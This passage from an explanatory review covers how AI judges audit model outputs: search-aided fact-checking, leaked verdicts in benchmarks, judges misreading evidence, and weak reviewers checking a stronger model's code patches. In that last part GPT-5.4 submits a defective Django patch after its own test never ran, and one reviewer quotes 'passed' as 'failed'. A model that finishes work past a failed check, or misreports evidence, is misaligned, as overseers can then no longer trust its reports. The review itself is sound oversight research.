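Claude 3 Haiku also improved on the political claims, from 64.1 to 71.3, while Vicuna, a small open model, got slightly worse. Results on three other fact-checking collections were similar to those on FEVER-v2.

Tian and colleagues suggest that the models had probably seen the relevant Wikipedia pages in training. That can't be the whole explanation, because HotpotQA is also built from Wikipedia and SAGE helped a great deal there. GPT-4 Turbo already scored 85 on FEVER-v2 without search, which left less room for improvement. It may also matter that the wrong HotpotQA answers were natural errors by language models. A judge model may share such errors, so search should be especially useful against them.

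Training dates also don't reliably show what an auditor knows. PolitiFact published its verdicts on the LIAR-New claims from October 2021 onwards. GPT-3.5's training data ended before then, while GPT-4 Turbo's covered the whole period. Yet GPT-4 Turbo gained 13 points from search and GPT-3.5 gained only 5, the opposite of what we would expect if memory were decisive. Tian and colleagues suspect that the stronger model reasons better and that models often can't recall what they saw in training. Better search queries may also have contributed.

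The effect of search also depends on whether a claim includes enough context. Search made no difference on political statements that annotators had judged complete enough to check. It helped on statements that lacked context, and on average it helped most when the missing context was a text, such as a document the statement referred to. When the location or speaker was missing, some models did much worse with search, possibly because they found information about the wrong place or person. SAFE's rewriting step can prevent some of these failures, but only if the missing detail appears elsewhere in the answer.

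Tian and colleagues also replaced the open web with a stored copy of Wikipedia. GPT-3.5 then scored between 49 and 50 on the political claims, compared with 59 without search and 60 with web search. Wikipedia is fairly reliable, but it seldom covers an individual politician's remark, so it often lacks the evidence needed to check one.

### Open web search against curated fact-checks

DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested the case where the collection almost always contains the point. They gave 15 models 6,137 claims that PolitiFact had checked between 2007 and 2024. For each claim, the models had to choose which of six labels PolitiFact had given it, from "True" to "Pants on fire", or reply that they had too little information.

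For the curated condition, the researchers had GPT-3.5 summarise more than 24,000 PolitiFact articles. For each claim, a retrieval system then gave the model the six summaries that best matched it. Four of the models also had web search, so the researchers could compare all the conditions (the scores are macro-F1 over the six labels):

| Model | No help | Web search | Curated summaries | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
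| GPT-4o | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

Web search greatly improved the GPT models' results and slightly worsened the Gemini models' results. Gemini 2.0 Flash cited a web page in only 14 of its 6,137 responses, and the Thinking version never cited one, so these runs probably show little about how Gemini would perform with good search results. The GPT comparison isn't perfectly controlled either, because OpenAI supplied the search versions as separate models.

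DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models are limited mainly by access to the right information, rather than by how they reason over it. The curated scores can't support that conclusion, because each summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict. The right summary was among the six for 98% of the claims, so a model could score highly by finding it and copying the label, without weighing the evidence itself.

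The curated condition is therefore closer to giving an auditor the answers than to giving it good sources. It shows that a database of past verdicts works very well for claims that someone has already checked. To measure the value of curated evidence, the researchers would have had to remove the verdicts from the summaries and ideally provide the documents that PolitiFact's journalists had used. An auditor of a new medical or legal answer might have access to such documents, but not to a verdict.

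### When search returns the verdict

The web search condition has a milder form of the same problem. With search, GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's article on the exact claim in 46% of its responses, and GPT-4o mini in 44%. It's unclear from these links how much of the gain came from copying the verdict, since a model may cite an article and also use other evidence. Finding the article is a good result for someone checking an old rumour, but the auditor will probably do worse than these scores suggest on claims nobody has checked yet.

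Tian and colleagues dealt with this by blocking PolitiFact, which had appeared as a source in their main GPT-4 Turbo runs more often than the next nine sites combined. In runs with a different search engine, GPT-4 Turbo scored 70.3 with PolitiFact available, 66.9 with it blocked, and 58.9 without search. About 70% of the gain from search therefore remained, although the uncertainty on each score is larger than the 3.4-point drop. GPT-3.5 scored 60.3 with or without PolitiFact.

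However, blocking one site doesn't remove every copy of a verdict. Other fact-checkers, including Snopes and Check Your Fact, were also among the ten most common sources in the main runs, and they often cover the same rumours. The 66.9 may still include some verdicts that the auditor looked up.

Tian and colleagues used recent claims, so GPT-3.5 couldn't have memorised the verdicts, which were published after its training ended, but it could still find them online during the test. To prevent that, the search tool would have to return only pages older than the fact-check. DeVerna and colleagues used the default search settings on claims going back to 2007, so most of the verdicts had been online for years.

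Specialist tests have the same weakness, because exam questions and their answers circulate widely. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured this on six collections of medical questions. Their agents were answering the questions, not auditing answers, but an auditor searching for the same questions would probably find the same pages. Their main agent, Tongyi DeepResearch, retrieved the answer to nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older collection drawn from medical exams. Another agent, Gemini Deep Research, visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions.

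Leaked answers don't explain every gain from search, though. On MedXpertQA, a newer and harder collection, search raised Tongyi DeepResearch's accuracy from 28% to 41%, but Wang and colleagues detected a leaked answer for only about 1% of the questions. Their detector misses some leaks, but it would have to miss a great many to explain this gain. Across all six collections, they estimate that leakage inflated scores by at most 4%. Some leaks may not have inflated scores at all, because the agent might well have answered correctly without them.

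Checking only known data-hosting sites would miss many leaks. In one case the agent found the answer on Chegg, a homework-help site, and adopted it immediately. Wang and colleagues therefore also compared the text of each retrieved page with the question and had a model check whether the page revealed the answer. They recommend publishing the agent's full search record, running tests in a closed environment without access to the answers, and using private or newly generated questions.

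SAGE's five question sets are all public, and its search step has no blocked sites or date limits, so some of its gains could come from leaked answers. Badshah and colleagues plan to release the snippets that their judges retrieved, so others could check for this.

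## Once the evidence is found, does the auditor read it correctly?

An auditor with search can fail because it doesn't find the evidence, or because it finds the evidence and still returns the wrong verdict. Many of the mistakes in SAGE's search loop were of the second kind. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds separately. The researchers saved what the auditor read and wrote, so they could follow each piece of evidence from the collection to the verdict. When the evidence was easy to find, nearly all the remaining errors came after the search.

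They used 293 claims: 100 from FEVER (claims based on Wikipedia), 93 from its harder successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC (real-world claims with evidence from the web). Annotators had labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and recorded the evidence they relied on. AVeriTeC also has a label for conflicting evidence. The auditor was a small open model, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters.

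### From the search to the verdict

The system checks a claim in four stages. Pavlíček and colleagues explain the stages with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France". Checking it takes three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France.

1. **Retrieval** returns up to 40 passages for a query. The main version combines keyword search with search by meaning, and a small model then ranks the results.
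2. **Search control** decides what to look for and whether to search again. The simplest version searches once, using the claim as the query. A more elaborate one that has found the first two passages can ask which country Alder is in.
3. **Selection** picks at most eight passages for the judge. The judge doesn't see the rest, and a newly found passage can push out one that it needs.
4. **Judgement** is a separate call to the model. The judge gives a verdict, marks whether each passage supports or refutes the claim, and explains its reasoning. Fixed rules then check the reply, and if the verdict breaks a rule, they change it to "not enough information".

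One FEVER claim states that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The search found a sentence saying that the holiday honours those contributions. The judge concluded in its reasoning that the claim was refuted and marked the passage as refuting it, but wrote "supported" in the verdict field. A rule then changed the verdict to "not enough information" because no passage supported it. The final answer was wrong even though the search and the reasoning were both correct.

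### Wrong verdicts with the evidence in hand

To test reading separately from searching, the researchers made the search very easy. The FEVER claims shared a store of 46 passages, and the FEVER 2.0 claims shared a store of 52. Each AVeriTeC claim had its own store, which held the annotators' questions and answers about that claim. A single search gave the judge complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any.

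The system still got 62 of the 228 wrong, and in 56 of those cases the judge had the complete evidence. Across all claims, accuracy was 81% on FEVER, 74% on FEVER 2.0 and 65% on AVeriTeC.

More searching couldn't help much here. The researchers tried four more elaborate procedures:

- a "gate" that asks whether the evidence is sufficient before it stops
- a "ledger" that starts from a list of questions
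- a controller that puts each answer into the next query
- an agent that chooses its own search tools

None was more accurate than the single search, and they used two to nine times as many model calls. The controller that chained its answers was 14 to 23 points less accurate, partly because it often failed to produce valid output.

The most common error was a verdict of "not enough information" on a claim that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The system made this error on 34 claims, and the judge had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The judge itself abstained on 15 of those 33, and on the other 18 a rule replaced its verdict with "not enough information".

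Most of the 15 abstentions seem to come from a strict standard of proof. Claude sorted them into groups, and no human independently checked the sorting, so the groups are rough. One passage described *Conquest of the Planet of the Apes* as a science-fiction film, and the judge didn't accept this as refuting the claim that it is a horror film. In four cases, the evidence showed that a claim came from a satirical or fabricated news story, but the judge objected that the passages didn't address the event itself. In another, the judge had the two counts needed to check a percentage but didn't divide one by the other.

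Some of this caution is defensible. A film can be both science fiction and horror, so a few of these "errors" may be disagreements about how much proof a verdict needs. The failure to do the division is harder to defend, and auditing specialist answers would require many such calculations.

### Rules that overturn correct verdicts

A verdict is of little use to a reader if nobody can trace it to a passage, and the rules exist to prevent that. There are four:

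- A verdict of "supported" or "refuted" needs at least one passage that the judge marked, with reasonable confidence, as pointing the same way.
- For "supported", the judge must also report that the evidence covers what the claim asserts.
- The judge must return "conflicting evidence" if its passages point in opposite directions, and only then.
- If the claim contains a reporting word such as "said" or "declared", a second model call checks whether the passages establish who said what, and when.

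With the small stores, the rules changed 24 verdicts to "not enough information". Ten of these had been correct, five had been wrong and became correct, and nine were wrong both before and after. Of the 18 overturned verdicts among the 33 abstentions, ten had been correct and eight had already been wrong, including five of the Labor Day kind.

The rules lowered accuracy on AVeriTeC from 71% to 65% but barely changed it on the two Wikipedia sets. By our count from the individual cases that Pavlíček and colleagues list, the judge correctly refuted 50 of the 66 false AVeriTeC claims (76%) before the rules were applied. Only 42 of those verdicts remained afterwards, which reduced the catch rate to 64%.

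The rule about reporting words caused seven of the ten lost verdicts. It triggered a review of 15 claims and blocked ten verdicts, seven of them correct. One claim, "35% of revenue goes to states", was reviewed because the rule treated the noun "states" as a verb. This is evidence against one crude word list, and a more careful trigger might do much less harm. Nobody would have spotted the problem from the final scores, which showed only that the system abstained too often.

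A rule that can only abstain also discards information. The judge had marked the passages correctly in all five Labor Day cases, so a rule that based the verdict on those marks would have got all five right.

### Do larger models read better?

To test whether these failures reflect a small model, Pavlíček and colleagues gave ten models, with between 9 and 122 billion parameters, the same passages for each of the 293 claims. Annotators had judged 215 of the claims to be supported or refuted, and all ten models abstained on some of these. The 9-billion-parameter model abstained on the fewest, 17, while the highest number was 82. Two larger Qwen models abstained on 37 and 28.

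The small model may not be the best reader. The researchers had used these claims while developing the system, and if they developed it with the small model, that model had an advantage. They also didn't check whether the passages in this test contained the complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been right.

Eight of the ten judge models sometimes contradicted their own reasoning, entering one verdict when all the passages they had marked with confidence pointed to the opposite one. This happened 27 times, and in 19 of those cases the passages pointed to the correct label. The effect of the rules ranged from a gain of four correct verdicts for one judge to a loss of fifteen for another. In total, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and added 22.

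None of these judges was a frontier model, but frontier models also miss errors even when they have the evidence. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 14 judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on the work of research agents, which search over many steps and then write a report with citations. The researchers copied parts of that work and had a model plant one error in each copy. In one copy the model swapped two citation markers, and in another it changed "selenate" to "selenite" in a sentence about fertilising crops. Two annotators checked every pair of original and copy. Each judge, working without tools, scored the two separately and succeeded only if it gave the original the higher score.

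The best judges succeeded on 45.7% of the errors in the agents' reasoning, 54.5% of those in their tool use and 47.5% of those in their final reports. A tie counted as a failure, so these figures aren't comparable with the 50% expected from guessing in a forced choice. Ties are probably why Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning errors.

The judges were particularly weak at checking claims against sources. GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of the 11 pairs where the agent had picked the wrong tool, but in only 20 of the 54 pairs where the agent had cited the wrong source or stated something that no source supported. Claude Opus 4.7, the best judge on those 54 pairs, scored the original higher in 28. The pattern doesn't hold for the final reports, where the top judge did better on missing, wrong or invented evidence (51.8%) than on relevance (39.7%).

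Most judges did much better when they scored one step or passage at a time instead of the whole record:

| Judge | Reasoning, whole record | Reasoning, one step | Report, whole | Report, one passage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 55.7% | 38.0% | 55.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 55.4% | 32.5% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7% | 20.0% | 14.5% | 34.0% |

These gains required no new evidence. But the judge seems to have scored exactly the step or passage that contained the planted error, so part of the gain may come from being shown where to look. An auditor in ordinary use would have to check every step, and each check could raise a false alarm. *Time to REFLECT* doesn't measure this risk.

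### When the evidence is hard to find

Pavlíček and colleagues then ran the same 293 claims against full collections. For the FEVER sets this meant 20.8 million Wikipedia passages, and for AVeriTeC 72,768 archived web documents. Accuracy with a single search fell by 17 to 29 points, and no search procedure recovered the loss:

| Claims | Small stores, one search | Full, one search | Full, gate | Full, ledger | Full, agent |
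| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FEVER | 81.0% | 62.0% | 65.0% | 63.0% | 66.0% |
| FEVER 2.0 | 74.2% | 57.0% | 55.9% | 57.0% | 51.6% |
| AVeriTeC | 65.0% | 36.0% | 34.0% | 37.0% | 42.0% |

Most of the differences between the last four columns are too small to mean much. When the researchers ran the single search again, its accuracy changed by two to five points, although the judge received the same passages for all but one claim. In a later run designed to reduce this variation, the gate scored one to four points higher than the single search.

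The agent had the largest gain on AVeriTeC, but not because it found more evidence. Of the 128 Wikipedia claims with evidence, it found the complete evidence for 98 and passed it to the judge for only 85. The single search gave the judge the complete evidence for 109. On 714 other Wikipedia claims that the researchers had not used before, the agent scored 54.2% and the single search 55.7%, though the agent made almost nine model calls per claim.

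On the Wikipedia claims, the search does not explain the whole drop in accuracy. The larger collection reduced the number of claims for which the judge had complete evidence from 127 to 109 of the 128. Yet the system was right on 101 of the 128 in both conditions, presumably because other passages were often good enough.

Nearly all the loss came from the 65 claims that the annotators marked as lacking enough information. The system was right on 49 of these with the small stores and on 14 with all of Wikipedia. For 39 of them, the small store contained nothing on the subject, so the lack of evidence was easy to detect. Wikipedia supplied passages on the subject, and the judge then usually returned "supported" or "refuted". Pavlíček and colleagues didn't check whether these new verdicts were well founded, so some of the annotators' labels may be wrong.

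On AVeriTeC, search was clearly a problem. The judge received all the web pages cited by the annotators for only 6 of 99 claims, and the collection contained all of them for only 39. The catch rate fell from 64% with the small stores to 30% with the full collections. The small stores had also contained the annotators' own answers, while the full collections contained raw web pages, which are harder to find and read.

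### Does the auditor know when it has too little?

The judge's overconfidence on the Wikipedia claims resembles an earlier result about models that answer questions, as opposed to auditing answers. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call retrieved text sufficient if it contains everything needed for a definite answer. They tested whether models answer correctly when the text is sufficient and abstain when it isn't. The questions were difficult ones, and people had judged whether each text was sufficient:

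| Model | Wrong answers, sufficient text | Wrong answers, insufficient text | Abstentions, insufficient text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 40.4% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 15.4% | 61.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 36.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemma 27B | 25.4% | 34.6% | 55.8% |

Retrieved text also made the models abstain less. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined to answer 84% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Some of that decrease is desirable, because the text often contained the answer, but Claude also answered many questions wrongly when the text didn't.

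Gemini 1.5 Pro did much better when it only had to say whether the text was sufficient. With a definition and one worked example, it agreed with the human labels in 93% of 115 cases. Asking about sufficiency in a separate step therefore looks promising, but abstaining whenever the text is insufficient would lose correct answers, because the models often answered correctly anyway. Joren and colleagues instead used both the sufficiency rating and the model's confidence to decide when it should answer. This raised the share of correct answers among those it gave by up to 10%.

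The gate in the fact-checking study also checked whether the evidence was sufficient, but it had little effect. With the full collections, the judge's input for 245 of the 293 claims was the same as after a single search. A 9-billion-parameter model may be too weak to detect missing evidence. A sufficiency check also can't detect false sources, because a text that clearly states a wrong answer still counts as sufficient under this definition.

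### Whether to improve the search or the reader

The error counts for the 228 claims with evidence show why the answer depends on the collection:

| What happened to the evidence | Errors, small stores | Errors, full collections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not in the collection | 0 | 37 |
| In the collection, but the search missed it | 0 | 28 |
| Found, but not selected for the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Complete evidence reached the judge | 56 | 20 |
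| Invalid output | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 62 | 90 |

Better search could have fixed none of these errors with the small stores and up to 28 with the full collections. A more complete collection could have fixed up to 37. The actual numbers would be lower, because the judge would misread some of the extra evidence. Some of the 20 errors in the fourth row may also be search failures, because for AVeriTeC the researchers could only check whether the judge had received a passage from each cited page, and it may have been the wrong passage.

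Accuracy alone doesn't show whether an auditor missed the evidence or misread it. Suppose two auditors each catch 60 of 100 errors. The first finds decisive evidence for 60 and reads all of it correctly, while the second finds it for all 100 and misreads 40. With perfect search, the first auditor would catch all 100 errors, but the second would still catch 60. In the formula from the opening section, the first auditor has p = 0.6 and k = 1, and the second has p = 1 and k = 0.6, with c = 0 for both.

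These counts come from a small model and general claims, so the balance may be different for specialist answers. Many FEVER claims can be checked against a sentence or two of an encyclopedia. A drug label or a statute has conditions and exceptions, so misreading probably causes a larger share of the errors there, although a current frontier model would also read better than this small one.

The builder can measure the balance on a sample of answers where the decisive evidence is known. For each answer, the system has to save the passages that reached the judge, the judge's verdict before any rules were applied, and the final verdict. If the passages lack the evidence, the builder needs to improve the collection, the search or the selection. Extra rounds of searching are one option, but they did little in this study. If the passages contain the evidence and the judge's verdict is wrong, the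 builder can have the judge check smaller pieces, tell it which inferences it may draw, or try another model. If the judge's verdict is right but the final verdict is wrong, the fault is in the rules.

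## Can running code let a weak auditor check a stronger model?

A software test either passes or fails, so an auditor has less to misread than with a web page or a drug label. This could help most when the auditor is weaker than the model it checks, for example when a developer uses an older model to check its newest one, or a small model to save money. Without tools, such an auditor has to judge work it may be unable to do itself. This is an example of what researchers call scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors.

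Checking is sometimes much easier than solving. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years of computing, but multiplying them to confirm the result takes an instant. Similarly, a program must handle every case to be correct, but one input that produces a wrong output proves it faulty, even to an auditor that doesn't understand the code. But someone has to find that input, which may be hard if the auditor wouldn't think of the bug.

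In experiments on code, most weak auditors made good use of a decisive test result when they were given one, but they did far worse when a model had to write the test first.

### Finding errors without tools

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) measured how well models find errors without tools. It contains five expert-checked collections of correct and flawed solutions, in subjects including medicine, maths, science, programming, law and Lojban, an invented language with a strict formal grammar. The medical errors are genuine mistakes GPT-4 made on exam questions. The errors in the maths, science and programming collections were inserted deliberately, mostly by GPT-4, and experts rewrote many of the science errors to make them subtler.

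Each cell gives the catch rate first and the false-alarm rate second:

| Answers | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3-mini |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Medical exam questions | 24% / 0% | 48% / 2% | 79% / 5% | 78% / 0% |
| Graduate science | 68% / 46% | 75% / 34% | 92% / 42% | 96% / 45% |
| Problems using theorems | 85% / 35% | 82% / 29% | 95% / 32% | 99% / 23% |
| Short Python programs | 64% / 29% | 58% / 18% | 93% / 19% | 98% / 3% |
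| Lojban, by sentence | 59% / 17% | 75% / 17% | 92% / 30% | 90% / 33% |

Llama missed three quarters of the wrong medical answers. On graduate science questions, the two strongest auditors caught over 90% of the flawed solutions but also rejected more than 40% of the correct ones. o3-mini judged the short programs almost perfectly without running them, so a code interpreter could have improved its accuracy only slightly.

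An auditor can also flag a flawed answer for the wrong reason. GPT-4o flagged 75% of the flawed science solutions, but its explanation matched the experts' first error in only 41%. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about which error comes first, since even a model that saw the correct and flawed solutions side by side matched the experts only 74% of the time. Llama's results on the medical answers are harder to explain this way, because it flagged 24% and identified the clinician's objection in 5%.

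Running code can't expose every kind of bad reasoning. One test used arguments that reached the right conclusion about a program through faulty reasoning, so running the program would only have confirmed the conclusion. The best model found the fault in 24% of the arguments, and a human programmer found it in 26%.

Versions of GPT-4 wrote most of the flawed solutions, and most of the auditors were newer models. A weak auditor checking a much stronger model would probably catch a smaller share of the errors.

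### The bug that looks like a fix

In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied weak auditors checking a stronger model. They had GPT-5.4 fix reported issues in ten open-source Python projects, which produced 154 patches (sets of code changes). The projects' official tests showed that 101 were defective. Of these, 76 omitted something the issue required, 9 broke something that had worked before, and 16 contained no change to the code.

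Six older or smaller models then reviewed the patches. A reviewer could accept a patch, reject it or answer "uncertain", and the majority of five votes decided the verdict. The reviewers couldn't run code themselves in the main experiments. A separate system gathered the evidence, and the researchers varied what each reviewer saw.

One patch was for Django, a framework for building websites. Its `isnull` filter selects records according to whether a field is empty. According to the issue, the filter should raise an error for any value other than `True` or `False`. GPT-5.4 added a check that raises an error if the value is `not in (True, False)`. The check looks right, but it still accepts the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to `True`.

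GPT-5.4 had also written a test that gives the filter the value 1 and expects an error. That test would have exposed the bug, but it never ran. The test program found no tests to execute, and GPT-5.4 finished anyway.

Guo and colleagues showed this patch to Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest reviewer, with different kinds of evidence. All five votes agreed each time:

- With the issue and the patch alone, it accepted the patch.
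- With organised but unchecked notes, it rejected the patch. The notes happened to mention that this kind of check "can be surprising for 0/1".
- With the failed official test, it rejected the patch again.

The second verdict is less impressive than it looks because the notes also contained general warnings, such as that the patch had changed test files, and these appear on good patches too. Llama rejected about 75% of the good patches in the full set when it was given notes of this kind.

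### More notes, more rejections

The notes list the changed code, the issue's requirements, warnings and possible missing work, but nothing in the system confirms that the warnings are right. On 32 patches that Guo and colleagues used to design the study, GPT-4.1 caught 27% of the defective patches when given the patch alone. With the notes, it rejected nearly every patch, including 10 of the 11 defective ones (91%) and 18 of the 21 good ones (86%).

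The researchers then tested all six reviewers on the other 122 patches, 90 of them defective. They compared the notes with the official test results:

| Reviewer | Catch rate, notes | False alarms, notes | Catch rate, official tests | False alarms, official tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 70% | 75% | 98% | 0% |
| Qwen-2.5-Coder (32B) | 69% | 66% | 96% | 9% |
| Qwen-2.5 (72B) | 43% | 44% | 91% | 47% |
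| GPT-OSS (120B) | 51% | 41% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen3 (235B) | 28% | 19% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69% | 62% | 100% | 0% |

An auditor that rejected patches at random would have the same catch rate and false-alarm rate. With the notes, no reviewer's catch rate was more than 10 points above its false-alarm rate, and two reviewers had catch rates below their false-alarm rates. The reviewers differed mainly in how often they rejected patches, and very little in how well they told good patches from bad ones.

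### What the official tests can prove

With the official test results, five of the six reviewers improved on both rates, and GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-4.1 made no errors. But the same tests also determined which patches counted as defective, so a short script that rejected every patch with a failed test would have got all 122 right without a language model.

This part of the study therefore shows that a weak reviewer can use a decisive result, but does not show that it can get one. In the formula from the opening section, the researchers set p to 1 and measured k. Guo and colleagues call the result an upper bound, since nobody reviewing a new patch would have the official tests. The tests are also imperfect labels, and Guo and colleagues cite earlier audits that found patches which passed such tests without solving the task.

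Some reviewers misread the official test results even when they were given them. Qwen-2.5-72B rejected 47% of the good patches. The researchers examined 198 of its wrong rejections, and in 173 the explanation contradicted the evidence it cited, typically by claiming that the tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed. Explicit instructions to treat the official results as decisive didn't fix this.

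Llama made the same mistake in all five votes on a correct patch to a PHP project. In one vote, it changed "passed" to "failed" when quoting the result. The issue included a detailed description of how the code had failed before the patch, which Llama apparently confused with the test result.

Guo and colleagues recommend having a program act on clear results directly, without asking a small model to interpret them. In another test, they gave reviewers 137 submissions with no code changes. Llama, shown only the issue and the empty patch, accepted 64 of them, although a single line of code could have rejected them all.

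### When a model has to write the test

The researchers also built a system that works without the official tests. It goes through up to four steps and stops once it has a verdict:

1. It rejects the patch if it contains no code changes.
2. It analyses the code without running it, and rejects the patch if it has introduced a definite error, such as using a name that nothing defines.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a test from the issue and the patch. The system first runs the test on the old code, and keeps it only if it fails because the requested behaviour is missing. It then runs the test on the patched code, accepting the patch if the test passes and rejecting it if it fails.
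4. If there is still no verdict, Llama-3.1-8B reviews the patch and the collected evidence, and may answer "uncertain".

Running each test on the old code filters out tests that can't detect the problem. For example, one Django issue asked for uploaded files to have consistent access permissions. Gemini wrote a test that saved two files in different ways and checked their permissions. The test failed on the old code, where one file had the wrong permissions, and passed on the patched code. The system correctly accepted the patch.

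Across 121 of the held-out patches, the system caught 76% of the defects and rejected 66% of the good patches. On 59 patches by Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 80% and 67%. It gave no verdict on 11% of the first set and 14% of the second.

These rates mostly reflect Llama's judgments, because the first three steps settled only 36 of the 121 patches. The other 85 reached Llama without decisive evidence, and Llama caused 19 of the 21 false alarms. With notes alone, Llama had caught 70% of defects and rejected 75% of good patches, so the whole system was only somewhat better.

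The generated tests gave little information about whether a patch was correct. Of the patches that failed one, 82% were defective, and of those that passed, 30% were correct. The published figures imply that these percentages come from about 21 patches, of which 11 failed (9 were defective) and 10 passed (3 were correct). Around 30% of all the patches that changed any code were correct, so passing a generated test barely changed the odds. Failing one raised the chance of a defect from about 70% to 82%. The sample is small and the increase modest, so Guo and colleagues seem too generous in regarding a failure as strong evidence.

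The same counts put p near 0.12, since the tests correctly exposed about 9 of the roughly 74 defective patches that contained code. With the official tests, p was 1.

Some tests checked too little. One failed on the old code and passed on the patch, but the patch was defective, and the test covered only part of what the issue required. Other tests demanded too much, including one that rejected the project's own correct fix because the test checked for behaviour nobody had asked for. The researchers also re-ran 18 failed tests in more faithful copies of the projects' software environments, but this produced no additional verdicts because the tests themselves were at fault.

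In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 could search the files and run commands itself. It reached a verdict on 55% of 40 GPT-5.4 patches and was wrong on 36% of those. On 20 Gemini patches, it reached a verdict on 45% and was wrong on 11% of those. The four-step system had higher error rates on both samples (46% and 33%), but it decided more cases. GPT-4.1 used fewer than one command per patch on average, so this was a weak test of what an auditor with tools can do. The experiment also lacked the relevant baseline, GPT-4.1 without tools on the same patches.

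### Training a small judge to write its own checks

A weak auditor may get more from an interpreter if it has practised using one. When Xu and colleagues simply gave Qwen3-8B a Python interpreter, it mostly became a worse judge. They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, and called the resulting judge TIR-Judge, short for tool-integrated reasoning.

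During an audit, the judge writes some reasoning and a piece of code, sees the output, and can repeat this before giving its verdict. The training set had about 26,000 examples in which one answer was known to be better. For each example, the model made eight attempts, and each attempt earned a reward:

reward = C × (0.1 + 0.9 × F)

C is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, and 0 otherwise. The reward is therefore 0 for a wrong verdict, 0.1 for a correct verdict with F = 0, and 1 for a correct verdict with F = 1. On chat and safety questions, F is 1 only if the judge doesn't use the interpreter, which discourages pointless calls.

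Training then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. Suppose four attempts at the same question earn 1, 1, 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.525, so training discourages the third attempt almost as much as the fourth, even though the third reached the right verdict. The model isn't trained on the interpreter's output, because it might then memorise results instead of learning to write useful code.

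The TIR-Judge-Zero version also learns from its own correct attempts. After a first round of reinforcement learning, the model makes several new attempts at each question. The researchers keep one correct, error-free attempt per question, preferring short ones with few tool calls. They fine-tune the original model on these and start another round. Another version first learns from 10,000 successful audits by Gemini 2.5 Flash. TIR-Judge-Zero did about as well, at an estimated cost of $690.

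In one example, the task was to write a letter entirely in capitals, using O at least 40 times. The trained judge wrote a few lines of Python that counted 58 Os in the first answer and 60 in the second, but found lower-case letters in the second, so it correctly preferred the first. Without tools, Qwen3-8B counted 23 and 20 Os and chose the second.

The improvement varied a lot by subject. These are percentages of correct choices between two answers in PPE Correctness, the collection on which the interpreter had helped Gemini most. RM-R1 is a judge of similar size (7 billion parameters) that other researchers trained to reason in text only:

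| Questions | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B with tool, untrained | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B | RM-R1 7B, text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructions a program can check | 58.4 | 60.8 | 80.8 | 53.0 |
| Maths | 80.2 | 85.2 | 94.0 | 91.2 |
| Programming | 57.8 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 60.5 |
| Mixed academic subjects | 73.8 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 67.3 |
| Graduate science | 57.3 | 56.0 | 58.5 | 62.6 |
| Average | 65.5 | 65.7 | 75.7 | 66.9 |

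TIR-Judge leads RM-R1 by 8.8 points on average, and nearly two thirds of that lead comes from instructions that a program can check, for example by counting letters. On graduate science, where a Python interpreter can't supply facts about subjects such as chemistry, TIR-Judge gained about a point over the untrained model and scored below RM-R1.

RM-R1 started from a different model and had different training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the tool's effect. Xu and colleagues therefore trained another version of their judge on the same data without the interpreter. The version with the interpreter was more accurate on reasoning and following instructions, but slightly worse on chat and safety.

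### Judges that inspect what an agent did

An auditor can run checks on more than programs. If an agent reports that it has changed a setting in an app, an auditor with access to the app can open it and look at the setting, rather than rely on the agent's record of its clicks and its confident summary.

*AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that could interact with the environment to judges that only read text, using 155 tasks and 516 records of agents' work in areas that included web search and graphical interfaces. The judges that could interact consistently did better. This setup is closer to ordinary use than handing a reviewer the official test results, because the judge has to gather the evidence itself. It also brings new problems, such as unstable website connections that can affect the verdict in search tasks.

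### Do weaker auditors gain more from tools?

A weak auditor misses more errors to begin with, so it has more room to improve, but it may also use tools less well. The formula from the opening section shows how these effects compete. If an auditor without tools catches a share c of all errors, and the tool doesn't change its verdicts on the errors that the tool can't settle, then:

gain in catch rate = p × (k − c)

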